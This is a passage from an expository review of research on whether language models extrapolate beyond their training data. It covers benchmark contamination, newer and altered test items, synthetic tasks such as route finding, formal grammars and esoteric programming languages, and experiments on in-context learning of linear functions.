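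A definition based on distance is more promising. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) considers all models of a given type that agree exactly on the training support, and defines extrapolation uncertainty as the most they can disagree on any text within a distance δ of that support. This uncertainty never decreases as δ increases. Similarly, the four rules in the sine example nearly agree on the training range and just past it, but differ widely at x = 3. Researchers still have to choose how to measure the distance between two texts.

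### Searching the training data

Measuring a task's distance from the training data also requires having the data, and the developers of leading models rarely publish theirs. Sometimes a model's output reveals part of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, on 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test items). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced more questions from the same test, with the reference answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and copied the misspelling "examble". When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, the model's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models.

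This method can prove that a model has seen an item, but a model that doesn't recite a test may still have trained on it. The most direct way to show that a task is new is to use a model whose training data researchers know completely.

Researchers who train a small model from scratch can leave a chosen region out of the training data and measure exactly how far each test case is from the data that remain. But a small model trained on an artificial task may behave differently from a large one trained on much of the web. It may fail where a larger model would succeed, or find a rule only because its data are unusually clean.

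Larger open models such as Olmo 3 are more realistic, but their data are harder to search. Reworded copies of test items are harder to find than exact ones, but exact search alone already finds many matches. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7% of the items in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, were contaminated in one open corpus.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show how much such searches miss. They searched Olmo 3's training data for items that match a test item in content, even if the wording differs, and had a language model judge the closest candidates. Although they searched only 1% of the pretraining data, along with all of the data used after pretraining, they found matches for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of CodeForces competition programming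 problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches. About half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was in the reinforcement learning data word for word, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.

A test item with no match in the training data can still be close to that data. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to at least 86%. It did not improve on a related benchmark, but its accuracy there was close to chance, so the comparison is weak. In a more realistic test, with four reworked versions of each problem per 10,000 training examples, three models gained 10 to 11 percentage points on problems that had no match.

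Whether all of this is contamination depends on the definition. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even when the example is more general. For example, they match one MBPP exercise to another program that flattens a nested list. People who expect models to learn general rules would say the model learned a method and then used it. The results give this view some support, since training on MBPP duplicates also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval from 55% to 67%.

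### Using items newer than the model

When outside testers can't search a model's training data, they can use problems that appeared after its knowledge cutoff. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared three models on competition problems from before and after their cutoffs. All three scored higher on the older problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap, at 14.4%. Memorization is a plausible explanation, but the newer problems may also have been harder.

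Only 29 problems, a fifth of the set, were newer than all three models. With so few problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points in either direction.

New benchmark items also don't stay new, because copies quickly spread to code repositories and discussion forums, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes. Even a benchmark with restricted access can reach a model indirectly, for instance if developers train the model on the output of another model that has been exposed to the items.

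The larger weakness of testing a model on material published after its training cutoff is that new material may closely resemble old material. A competition problem from last month may need the same trick as one from 1985, so a model that solves it may have extrapolated very little. If the answer depends on news from after the cutoff, a failure may show only that the model lacked the information.

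### Disguising or altering the inputs

Testers can also change a familiar problem. They can disguise it by changing the wording but not the solution, as when testers replaced "blue block" with unrelated words for GPT-4. They can also alter it so that the correct solution changes and a memorized one no longer works.

Disguising a problem can make a model seem better or worse at extrapolating than it is. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that several partial clues in a reworded question may together be enough for a model to recall what it memorized. Spiesberger and colleagues' definition still counts a disguised copy of a training problem as a duplicate, so success on it is not evidence of going far beyond the data. But strange names and codes also make a problem harder to read, for people as well as models, so a model may fail even though it has learned the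 underlying rule.

Altering the tasks is a better way to detect memorization. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test called MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops suggest that familiarity with the original tasks helped. But both models kept more than four fifths of their original success rate, and part of the drop could be because the altered tasks are harder. To separate the two explanations, testers would need results from a model that had seen neither version.

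The kind of mistake a model makes can be more informative than how far its score drops. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose experiments the same paper partly repeats, found that Kimi K3.1 sometimes stated grading rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old one. Greater difficulty could explain more errors in general, but not why the model's answer fits a version of the task it was not given.

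## How performance changes with distance from the training data

Researchers have tested how accuracy changes with distance from the training data, both in small models trained on artificial tasks and in leading models. They tested the leading models on tasks that are very rare in the training data or that a program had just generated.

### A rule that carries past the support

With artificial languages, researchers can say exactly where the training data end. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues trained small models on a language whose strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Every string has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come first. The researchers then gave the models the prompt bbaab, which breaks the rule about order. No training string starts this way, so the prompt lies outside the training distribution, but a model can still make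 the numbers equal by adding one more a. Mészáros and colleagues use the term "rule extrapolation" for continuing to follow one rule when the prompt has already broken another.

One study compared five network designs on six formal languages. The transformer did best on the four languages with more complex rules, but badly on one in which every string must have an even number of a's. Given prompts that the training distribution could not produce, it obeyed that rule 44.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86.2% for the LSTM, an older design. But it obeyed the rule only 39.3% of the time on ordinary prompts, so distance from the training data can't explain the failure. In many of the training runs, the transformer had probably not learned the rule.

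### Unfamiliar behavior and unfamiliar structure

A case outside the support can be close to it or far from it. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured this distance for short arithmetic programs. Each program takes a number x and applies up to six operations to it, chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. They listed every such program and discarded those with too few valid outputs, which left about 7 million. The model receives 1,000 input-output pairs, and any program it writes that reproduces them all counts as correct.

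They measured the distance between two programs in two ways:

- Semantic distance compares what the programs do. Voigt and colleagues run each program on the same inputs, rescale the outputs so that only the shape of the curve matters, and compress the curve into 32 numbers. The distance is the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers.
- Syntactic distance compares how the programs look on the page. They break each program into small overlapping pieces that record which operation applies to what, and compress these into 32 numbers as well.

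The programs x and log(exp(x)) look different but always give the same output, so their semantic distance is zero. The programs sin(x) + x and exp(x) + x differ in only one function, yet their outputs are very different.

Voigt and colleagues then tested density generalization, the ability to cope with a change in how often each kind of example occurs while the support stays the same, and support generalization, the ability to cope with examples from outside that support.

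The density generalization experiment used three training sets of a million programs each, one favoring variety in behavior, one favoring variety in structure, and one favoring both. A separate model was trained on each set, and all three models were tested on new programs chosen in the same three ways. The table gives the share of problems each model solved in one attempt.

| Variety in the training programs | Test: both | Test: behavior | Test: structure |
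|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The model with variety in behavior lost about two thirds of its accuracy when the mix of programs changed, even though every test was within the support of its training data. The model with both kinds of variety scored about 19% on all three tests, so the other tests weren't simply harder. A model can therefore do very badly on tests within the support, which is a problem for any theory that places the important boundary at the edge of the support.

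To test support generalization, Voigt and colleagues found the center of all the programs by either semantic or syntactic distance and drew a sphere, rather than a convex hull, around the nearest 80%. They trained a model only on programs inside the sphere, then tested it on new programs from inside and outside. With semantic distance, the model solved 13.1% of the problems on both sides. With syntactic distance, it solved 18.8% inside and 13.0% outside, a loss of almost a third. Ten attempts per problem raised the syntactic scores to 41.6% inside and 30.5% outside, a similar relative gap.

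The model therefore got worse at unfamiliar structures but did not collapse. The measured drop could overstate or understate the effect of distance. Unusual structures may be harder to produce even for a model that has trained on them, so distance may explain only part of the drop. But the scoring accepts any program with the right behavior. If the target is log(exp(x)), a model can answer x and get full credit without writing anything unfamiliar, so the 13.0% may overstate how often the model produced a new structure. The outer region also begins at the boundary, so it contains near cases as well as far ones.

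Distance to the nearest training program is a finer measure. When Voigt and colleagues tested models outside their training distribution, the problems the models solved were on average closer to a training program than those they failed. In the test set with both kinds of variety, where nearly every problem had a training program close to it, solved and failed problems were about equally close.

Voigt and colleagues found that the models did no worse on programs whose behavior was unfamiliar. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the models generalize by "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", interpolating between known programs instead of composing new ones from first principles, because a model that looked up programs with similar behavior should do worse when the behavior is unfamiliar. It seems more likely that the models learned how operations shape a curve, but had trouble writing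 arrangements of operations unlike those in their training data.

Larger models did better in every test, but the gains were log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing added about the same number of percentage points. If each tenfold increase added five points, going from 20% to 40% would take 10,000 times as much computing. The performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar structure grew with more computing, while unfamiliar behavior still did not lower performance.

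These trends may not hold for leading models. The largest network had only eight layers and took about a day to train on a single graphics card. The models also had to write each program without any intermediate reasoning, so they couldn't draft one, check it against the input-output pairs and revise it.

### New maps and longer routes

An answer can also be unfamiliar because it has to be longer than any in the training data. Length generalization is the ability to apply a rule learned on short cases to longer ones.

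Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, separated the effect of length from the effect of a new setting. They trained eight-layer models to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. Given a starting point and a destination, the model has to write the whole route at once as a series of moves north, south, east or west. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving* compares this kind of task to learning to walk the shortest routes in New York and then doing the same in Paris with a map.

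Tong and colleagues first trained the models on random walks through all the maps, including the test maps, rather than putting a map in the prompt. They then trained the models on shortest routes from only one map. In the analogy, the person has wandered around both cities but has practiced shortest routes only in New York, so the streets of Paris are familiar and only using the skill there is new.

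The models found a shortest route more than 90% of the time on maps for which they had seen no shortest routes, as long as the route was no longer than those in training. This held across maps of different sizes and with different shares of blocked connections.

Even on the training map, success fell to 77.4% for longer routes of 21 to 30 steps and 53.0% for routes of 31 to 40 steps. Small errors may add up over more steps, or the model may be able to handle each part of a route but not reliably put the parts together. To distinguish these explanations, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts short enough to fall within the training range and had the model solve each separately.

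Let L mean that the model solves the long route, and H that it solves both parts. Then

P(L) = P(L given H) × P(H) + P(L without H).

The model solved 53.0% of routes of 31 to 40 steps, including 6.1% where it solved the full route but not both parts separately (0.589 × 0.796 + 0.061 = 0.530). It solved both parts 79.6% of the time, and should have solved about that share of the full routes if the accumulation of errors were the whole explanation. But when it could solve both parts, it solved the full route only 58.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for routes of 21 to 30 steps. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability: the model can apply a rule reliably over short stretches, but becomes less reliable when it has to keep applying the rule for longer than it did in training.

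The comparison slightly exaggerates the instability. Splitting the route gives the model a point on a shortest route, which it would otherwise have to find. Some failures on full routes may therefore come from choosing the wrong general direction at the start rather than from failing to keep applying the rule.

Tong and colleagues then looked for ways to improve both results. For new maps, coverage mattered most. Coverage is the share of locations on the training map that appeared in the example routes. Success leveled off at about 90% once coverage reached 64%. Pairing each location with more destinations could not make up for low coverage. Training on many different questions also worked better than training on several answers to the same question. With a small training set, one answer per question gave 94% success on new maps, compared with 82% for fewer questions with up to 32 answers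 each.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on about 1,000 mathematics problems. In one category, its accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many combinations of operations as possible, but only to 72% when there were fewer problems with ten solutions each.

Good coverage did not solve the problem of length, but success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90% when routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the training data. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even in much larger numbers, and routes of 80 steps made the model worse. However, a 30-step route is no longer beyond the training range once the data include 34-step routes, and there is no sign that the added examples taught the model to go beyond that new range.

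Reinforcement learning did not raise the limit either. Tong and colleagues rewarded the model for each correct shortest route, starting from models that had already trained on example routes. This made long training runs more stable, because repeated training on the same examples eventually made the ordinary models worse. But on new maps and on longer routes, reinforcement learning never beat the best model trained on examples alone. (Reinforcement learning did help more with route planning in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), which tested models that read images.)

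Extra computing at the time of answering helped at every route length. The researchers had the model write ten routes and kept either the most common or the shortest one. Choosing the shortest worked better, but success still fell steeply as routes got longer.

These results apply to models that must write the full answer directly. A model that could reason in steps might instead choose a halfway point and solve two short problems. Tong and colleagues' models solved short problems fairly well.

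### Unseen grammars

Reasoning models can write intermediate steps, but length still caused them trouble in *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The prompt contains a grammar, which is a list of replacement rules, and a string of symbols. The model has to decide whether the grammar can produce the string. For example, if the rules replace S with A B, A with x, and B with y, then S can produce xy but not yx. A program generates the rules at random, and there are so many possible grammars that the one in the prompt is almost certainly absent from the training data.

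Petty and colleagues used 200 grammars that varied widely in their number of rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols. They tested OpenAI's models in spring 2025, so the scores are for an earlier generation of models. The best model, o3, got 70.4% right, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2%, GPT-4.1 nano 54.1% and GPT-4.1 53.9%. Three small open models scored just under 50%.

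Most of the models did well on small grammars and short strings, even though every grammar was new. Their accuracy fell gradually as the number of rules grew and was close to chance for the largest grammars. It also fell as the strings got longer, most sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols.

Part of the reason is that the models stopped using the correct method. With standard methods, the work grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string of 40 symbols takes eight times as much work as one of 20. The models' reasoning grew longer with the strings only up to about a dozen symbols at most, then got shorter. Even at its longest, it used only about a tenth of the available tokens. The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, shifted from deriving the string step by step to guessing from superficial features such as its length. The scores on long strings therefore don't show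 how well the models could have done if they had kept using the correct method.

A short computer program can apply that method to any of these grammars without stopping early or making mistakes. A model that can write and run code might do much better than one that has to work through every step in text. Tests with obscure programming languages show that this difference can be large.

### Little-used programming languages

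*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests whether leading models can solve 80 programming problems in five languages that almost nobody uses for practical work. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change the numbers in it. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid, and a Whitespace program consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs read like scenes from a play, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions.

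Sharma and Chopra counted the projects tagged with each programming language on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a rough guide to how much of that language is in the training data. They found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than nine in any one of the obscure languages with the documentation in the prompt. GPT-5.4, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, solved nine (11.2%) in Befunge-98 when it could see the results of running its code and revise it up to five times. The other models' best scores across all languages and prompting methods were 10.0% for o4-mini, 7.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 2.5% each for Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Including three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage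 points on average.

These results look like the collapse in performance we would expect from a hard limit on extrapolation. The problems came in four levels of difficulty, and no model solved any above the easiest level. GPT-5.4 solved 9 of the 20 easiest problems in Befunge-98 and none of the other 60.

The models' scores don't closely follow the amount of code available in each language. Every model scored zero on Whitespace, even though it has more GitHub projects than Befunge-98. The kinds of error also differed between languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, at least 70% of GPT-5.4's first attempts broke the rules of the language and could not run. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it more often wrote a valid program that did the wrong thing. These languages are awkward by design, so the low scores reflect both their difficulty and the models' unfamiliarity with them.

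A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to coding agents. They left out Unlambda because running it was too slow. The agents could edit files, run their code as often as they liked, and reuse their work from earlier problems. They had three chances to submit each solution for hidden tests. The results were completely different:

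| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

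GPT-5.4 went from solving no problems in the Whitespace programming language to solving all of them, with no change to its training data. Its earlier score of zero therefore can't have reflected a fixed limit on its ability in that language.

For the obscure languages Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. They ran the generated code and corrected the Python program when it failed. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test.

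When the researchers banned this approach, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Generating the code from JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python in most cases, so the benefit came from working in a familiar language. Sharma and colleagues also report that the ban made little difference on Whitespace and Shakespeare, where the agents could usually write the code directly.

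The successful agents made the task more like their training data by writing Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code. This replaces a long answer in an unfamiliar language with a shorter one in a familiar language, which an ordinary computer then expands into Brainfuck without error. A Python program can name the parts of a calculation and reuse them, while someone writing Brainfuck by hand has to keep track of every position in memory over thousands of symbols, a difficulty close to the one Tong and colleagues found with long routes.

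Written advice alone did not enable weaker models to do this. When advised to use a generator, Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems. It solved 64 when the researchers also supplied a small library of working helper code, which contained no solutions to the problems. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library added. Haiku 4.5 solved fewer than 10 in both cases.

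These results show that testing a model without tools can greatly underestimate how far it can get from familiar material. They don't prove that the models went beyond the support of their training data, because all of the languages are public, and Sharma and colleagues claim only that they are much rarer than mainstream ones.

### Which kinds of distance matter

Performance drops little in a new setting when the steps are familiar. The route-finding models could find routes on new maps, and the arithmetic models could match unfamiliar curves as well as familiar ones. Performance drops when the answer has to take an unfamiliar form, and most reliably when it needs a longer chain of steps than the model was trained on. This pattern supports the idea that models learn general rules, but it also shows that a model can learn a rule and still fail to apply it for as many steps as a problem needs.

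In the tests that measured distance or length directly, accuracy declined without a sudden break at the edge of the training data. This fits a limited ability to extrapolate better than a complete inability. The sharpest drop, in the obscure programming languages, disappeared for the strongest models once they could run code. Long chains of steps may therefore be a more serious obstacle than unfamiliar material. Tools and reliable checking can also help more with long chains than with unfamiliar material.

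## Whether examples in the prompt can teach a new function

GPT-5.4 learned to solve problems in Whitespace from what it could read and try out while it worked, with no change to its weights. This is a form of in-context learning, and researchers disagree about what it involves. Some think the examples in a prompt can teach a model a function (a rule that gives an output for each input) that it never encountered in training. Others think the examples only help the model choose among functions it already learned in training. If the second view is right, good prompts can make better use of what a model learned in training but can't take it far beyond its training data.

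A commercial model that correctly continues "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20" may have built a new function or slightly adjusted an old one. To tell these apart, researchers mostly use small transformers trained from scratch only on numbers.

### Learning unseen linear functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer on linear functions, which multiply each number in the input by a fixed weight and add up the results. With the weights 2 and 3, for example, the input (4, 1) gives 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. Each input in the study had 20 numbers, so each function had 20 weights, together called its weight vector. For every training prompt, a program picked new random weights and inputs and computed the outputs. The model had to predict each output from its input and the input-output pairs before it.

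Statisticians estimate a linear function's weights from examples using least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error on those examples. The trained model did about as well as least squares on functions it had never seen. After 40 examples its error was 0.0006, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

Memorization can't explain the model's accuracy on new functions. The model was trained on 32 million weight vectors, but even the best of them would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new function. When Garg and colleagues used only 10,000 different weight vectors in training, the best one would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the model still did about as well as before. It must have learned to calculate the weights from the examples.

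But the new functions were still within the support of the training data. The program drew the weights for both the training and test functions from the same normal distribution, which gives every weight vector some chance of appearing. So the result rules out only the simplest form of selection, in which a model looks up a stored function. A model might still use the examples to select a family of functions, such as the linear ones, and then find the member that fits best.

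### The case for selection

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on two families of functions at once. In one experiment, half of the training prompts contained points on a straight line and half contained points on a wave. The model learned to recognize which family a prompt came from and made good predictions for both. In similar experiments with other pairs of families, having to choose between them barely reduced the model's accuracy.

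They then gave the model points from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when either part dominated but erratic when both had substantial weight, even though it could handle each part separately. The model handled waves with fairly rare frequencies, but its predictions broke down as the frequencies became so extreme that the training data contained hardly any like them. The training frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than one in 10 million lay below 0.01 or above 5.

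Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained one transformer on linear functions, one on quadratic functions and one on small neural networks, then tested each on the other two kinds of function. With enough examples in the prompt, each model did about as well as an ordinary fitting program restricted to the kind of function in its training data. For instance, the model trained on linear functions answered a quadratic prompt much as a program looking for the best linear fit would.

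A fourth model, trained on all three families, did about as well on new kinds of function, such as cubics and square roots, as whichever single-family model did best. The model tends to use the function from its training that makes the smallest errors on the examples in the prompt, which Wang and colleagues call the low-test-error preference.

Suppose a model has learned only y = x and y = 3x, which were equally common in its training, and the prompt contains the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which lie on the curve y = x². The squared errors total 0 + 4 + 36 = 40 for y = x and 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 for y = 3x. If the outputs in training included random noise with a variance of 4, Bayes' rule makes y = 3x more likely by a factor of e^((40 − 8)/(2 × 4)) = e⁴, or about 55. At x = 10, the model answers roughly 30, but the correct answer is 100. More points from the curve could change how much weight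 the model gives each line, but they could never make it produce the curve.

Wang and colleagues prove a more general version for a model trained on a mixture of groups of linear functions. For any two groups A and B,

(weight of A ÷ weight of B after the examples) = (weight of A ÷ weight of B before) × e^(I + E).

The quantity I depends on how closely the inputs in the prompt resemble those paired with each group in training. E depends on how well each group's functions fit the examples, and by the theorem, it is never negative when A fits better than B.

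The theorem describes a predictor that has learned its training distribution perfectly. In the experiments, the best single-family model on all four new kinds of function was the one trained on small neural networks, which can imitate many curves. If a family is broad enough, selecting from it can be hard to distinguish from learning a new function.

Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024. They invented random rules that assigned each word one of ten labels, and gave the model examples in the prompt. It got about 10% right, no better than guessing. It did far better when the same word-label pairs recurred, so that it could copy the label from earlier in the prompt. A small transformer learned the task well after training on it, so this type of network can do the task.

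### Leaving out part of a family

Wang and colleagues tested models on new families of functions, while Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left part of a single family out of training. They used linear functions with ten weights and fixed the length of every weight vector at 1, so that functions differed only in the direction of their vectors. They chose one direction as the center and trained only on functions within a certain angle of it. This training region is called a cap. On a globe, with the center at the north pole, a 60-degree cap would cover everything from the pole down to 30 degrees north, and a 180-degree cap would cover the whole sphere.

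Goddard and colleagues trained 12 transformers, with caps from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. Each prompt contained up to 50 examples. They tested every model on functions in 5-degree bands extending almost to the point opposite the center.

A pure selector is a model that always answers with a function from its cap, so its best choice for a function outside the cap is the nearest one inside. With the random inputs used here, the average squared error between two functions at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ. If the cap is 60 degrees and the correct function is at 90 degrees, the nearest training function is 30 degrees away, and the selector's error would be 2 − 2 cos 30° = 0.27. For a function at 175 degrees, its error would be about 2.8, much worse than the error of 1 from always answering zero.

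Models with caps below about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it, though those with caps of 45 degrees or more had some success outside. Models with caps of about 120 degrees or more did almost equally well across the entire sphere. A pure selector with a 120-degree cap would have an error of 0.85 on functions at 175 degrees, because the nearest training function is 55 degrees away.

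The models solved functions outside the cap, which is strong evidence against the hull condition in the Novelty Horizon, at least if each point is a whole task. An average of different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1, so every function outside the cap is also outside the convex hull of the training functions.

However, the wide caps leave out less of the sphere than their angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most directions are close to a right angle from any chosen center, so a 120-degree cap covers about 94% of the sphere. The models still had to handle functions far from any training example, but their training covered most of the space. High dimensions can't fully explain the models' success, because the change also came at around 120 degrees in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75% of the sphere.

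Goddard and colleagues found the same kind of transition under other conditions. Adding noise to the outputs moved it to about 135 degrees, where it also occurred when the model had to sort inputs into two classes. For small neural networks, it occurred at about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the researchers drew the networks' weights. Transformers with two, three and ten layers all showed the transition at about 120 degrees.

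The number of training functions mattered as well as their range. In a further experiment, the researchers trained 480 models, each on between 4 and 2,048 different functions. With too few functions, models learned those functions but not new ones, even inside the cap. With many functions from a narrow cap, they could solve new functions only within that cap. Models succeeded everywhere only when trained on many functions from a wide cap.

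### How a model can beat the optimal method for its training data

For each cap, the optimal Bayesian estimator is the best possible way to predict outputs for the training functions. It averages over every function in the cap, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. But it gives every function outside the cap a probability of zero, which no number of examples can raise, so on those functions it can do no better than the pure selector.

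The transformers with wide caps beat this estimator outside the cap because they had not learned it exactly. Their predictions were much closer to those of least squares, which treats all directions alike.

A likely reason is that information about the cap's edge helps very little during training. Without noise, ten examples determine ten weights, so least squares is then exact and the information helps only when there are fewer examples. The models with narrow caps did learn to use this information, and with few examples they beat least squares inside the cap. But a 120-degree cap rules out only 6% of directions, so using its edge improves predictions only slightly. Noise makes it harder to determine the weights, so information about the cap stays useful at larger numbers of examples, which fits the later transition at 135 degrees.

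These results also limit how far Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to real models. An ideal predictor would learn exactly which functions its training data contain, but a real network falls short of this and may therefore learn a simpler, more general method.

A transformer's general method for learning from examples in the prompt may not last through training. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reports that transformers trained on artificial documents, each with its own mix of topics, first develop a general in-context solution and then replace it with one specialized for the training topics. The amount of text a model can train on before it specializes grows in proportion to the number of topics times the size of the vocabulary. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that transformers use different mechanisms to recognize stored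 tasks and to generalize, and that the balance between them depends on the variety of tasks.

Even the models that covered the whole sphere had limits. Goddard and colleagues report that models with caps of 45 degrees or more could also handle weight vectors shorter than those in training, but report no such success with longer ones. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) found that every model it trained from scratch had a boundary value, and that accuracy dropped sharply when a function's output went above this value or below its negative. Least squares has no such boundary, so these models had learned something that matches it only over a certain range, like the polynomials that approximate the sine.

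Goddard and colleagues also discuss earlier experiments in which transformers failed on functions at right angles to every function in their training. This is consistent with their own result, because even a narrow cap contains functions that use all ten directions a little, whereas the functions in the earlier tests used only directions that training left out. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) measures diversity in a related way, by how many separate directions the groups of training tasks cover, and uses this measure to explain why in-context learning "appears to achieve" out-of-distribution generalization.

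### Rules that work for any token

Varied training data also help with rules about symbols. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks on two patterns, ABA and ABB. Given "cup tree tree, moon sand", the model should answer "sand", because the example follows ABB. Given "cup tree cup, moon sand", it should answer "moon". (The actual experiments used arbitrary tokens instead of English words.)

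A model could solve such problems with a general rule or with shortcuts tied to particular tokens. To tell these apart, Li and Webb measured the network's average internal activity for each pattern at the third token, where the pattern becomes clear. On a new prompt, they subtracted the average for its own pattern from the network's activity at that token and added the average for the other pattern. If the network represents the pattern independently of the tokens, this should switch its answer to the one the other pattern requires. The flip rate is the share of answers that switch.

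With a vocabulary of 100 tokens the flip rate was 5%, but from 500 tokens upward it was close to 100%. Adding rules also raised the rate, which reached 95% for a model with 100 tokens and ten rules. The rate also rose with the number of different training prompts, from almost 0% with 200 prompts to 100% with 100,000.

Li and Webb also tested whether the general rule made a practical difference. They trained some models on data in which half the tokens appeared only in role A and half only in role B, then reversed the roles at test time. Models with the small vocabulary did well on ordinary prompts but failed on reversed ones, while models with larger vocabularies did well on both. Networks without attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other, showed the same pattern. This suggests that the variety of the data matters more here than the design of the network.

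The models still only had to apply rules from their training to tokens in new roles. They didn't learn a third pattern from the prompt. Longer training also had the opposite effect to the one in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*. With small vocabularies, models first used a shortcut and developed the general rule only after much more training. So we can't assume that longer training always makes in-context learning more general, or always less general.

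### Random languages and hidden maps

The small models had trained on many tasks of the same type as the test. Deployed language models have had much more varied training, but may never have practiced a particular type of task. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) tested deployed models on very simple, randomly chosen languages in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*.

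Each language comes from an imaginary machine with three states. The machine reads a string of the letters a, b and c, and each letter either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. Every state has an output, 0 or 1. In the main task, the model is given 30 letters and the machine's output after each of the first 29, and has to predict the last output.

Gupta and colleagues compared the language models with n-gram models, which are among the simplest ways to predict text. An n-gram model takes the last n − 1 symbols, looks for the same sequence earlier in the text and predicts the symbol that usually came next. For example, if the text ends in "1a0a", a 5-gram model looks for an earlier "1a0a" and predicts 1 if a 1 followed it. If it finds no match, it searches for a shorter sequence.

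None of the language models did as well as a 4-gram model when the prompt gave no information about the structure of the problem. The 4-gram model got 91.1% right, and a 6-gram model got 93.5%. The best language model was Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, at 88.7%. GPT-5, a reasoning model from August 2025, got 83.6%. Always guessing the more common output would have given 68.9%.

The reasoning models' results changed when Gupta and colleagues explained the structure. In one prompt, they said that a three-state machine had produced the outputs. In another, they described the machine as a house whose rooms had red or green walls and portals to other rooms. The table shows the better of the two scores.

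| Model | Structure not explained | Structure explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 82.6% |
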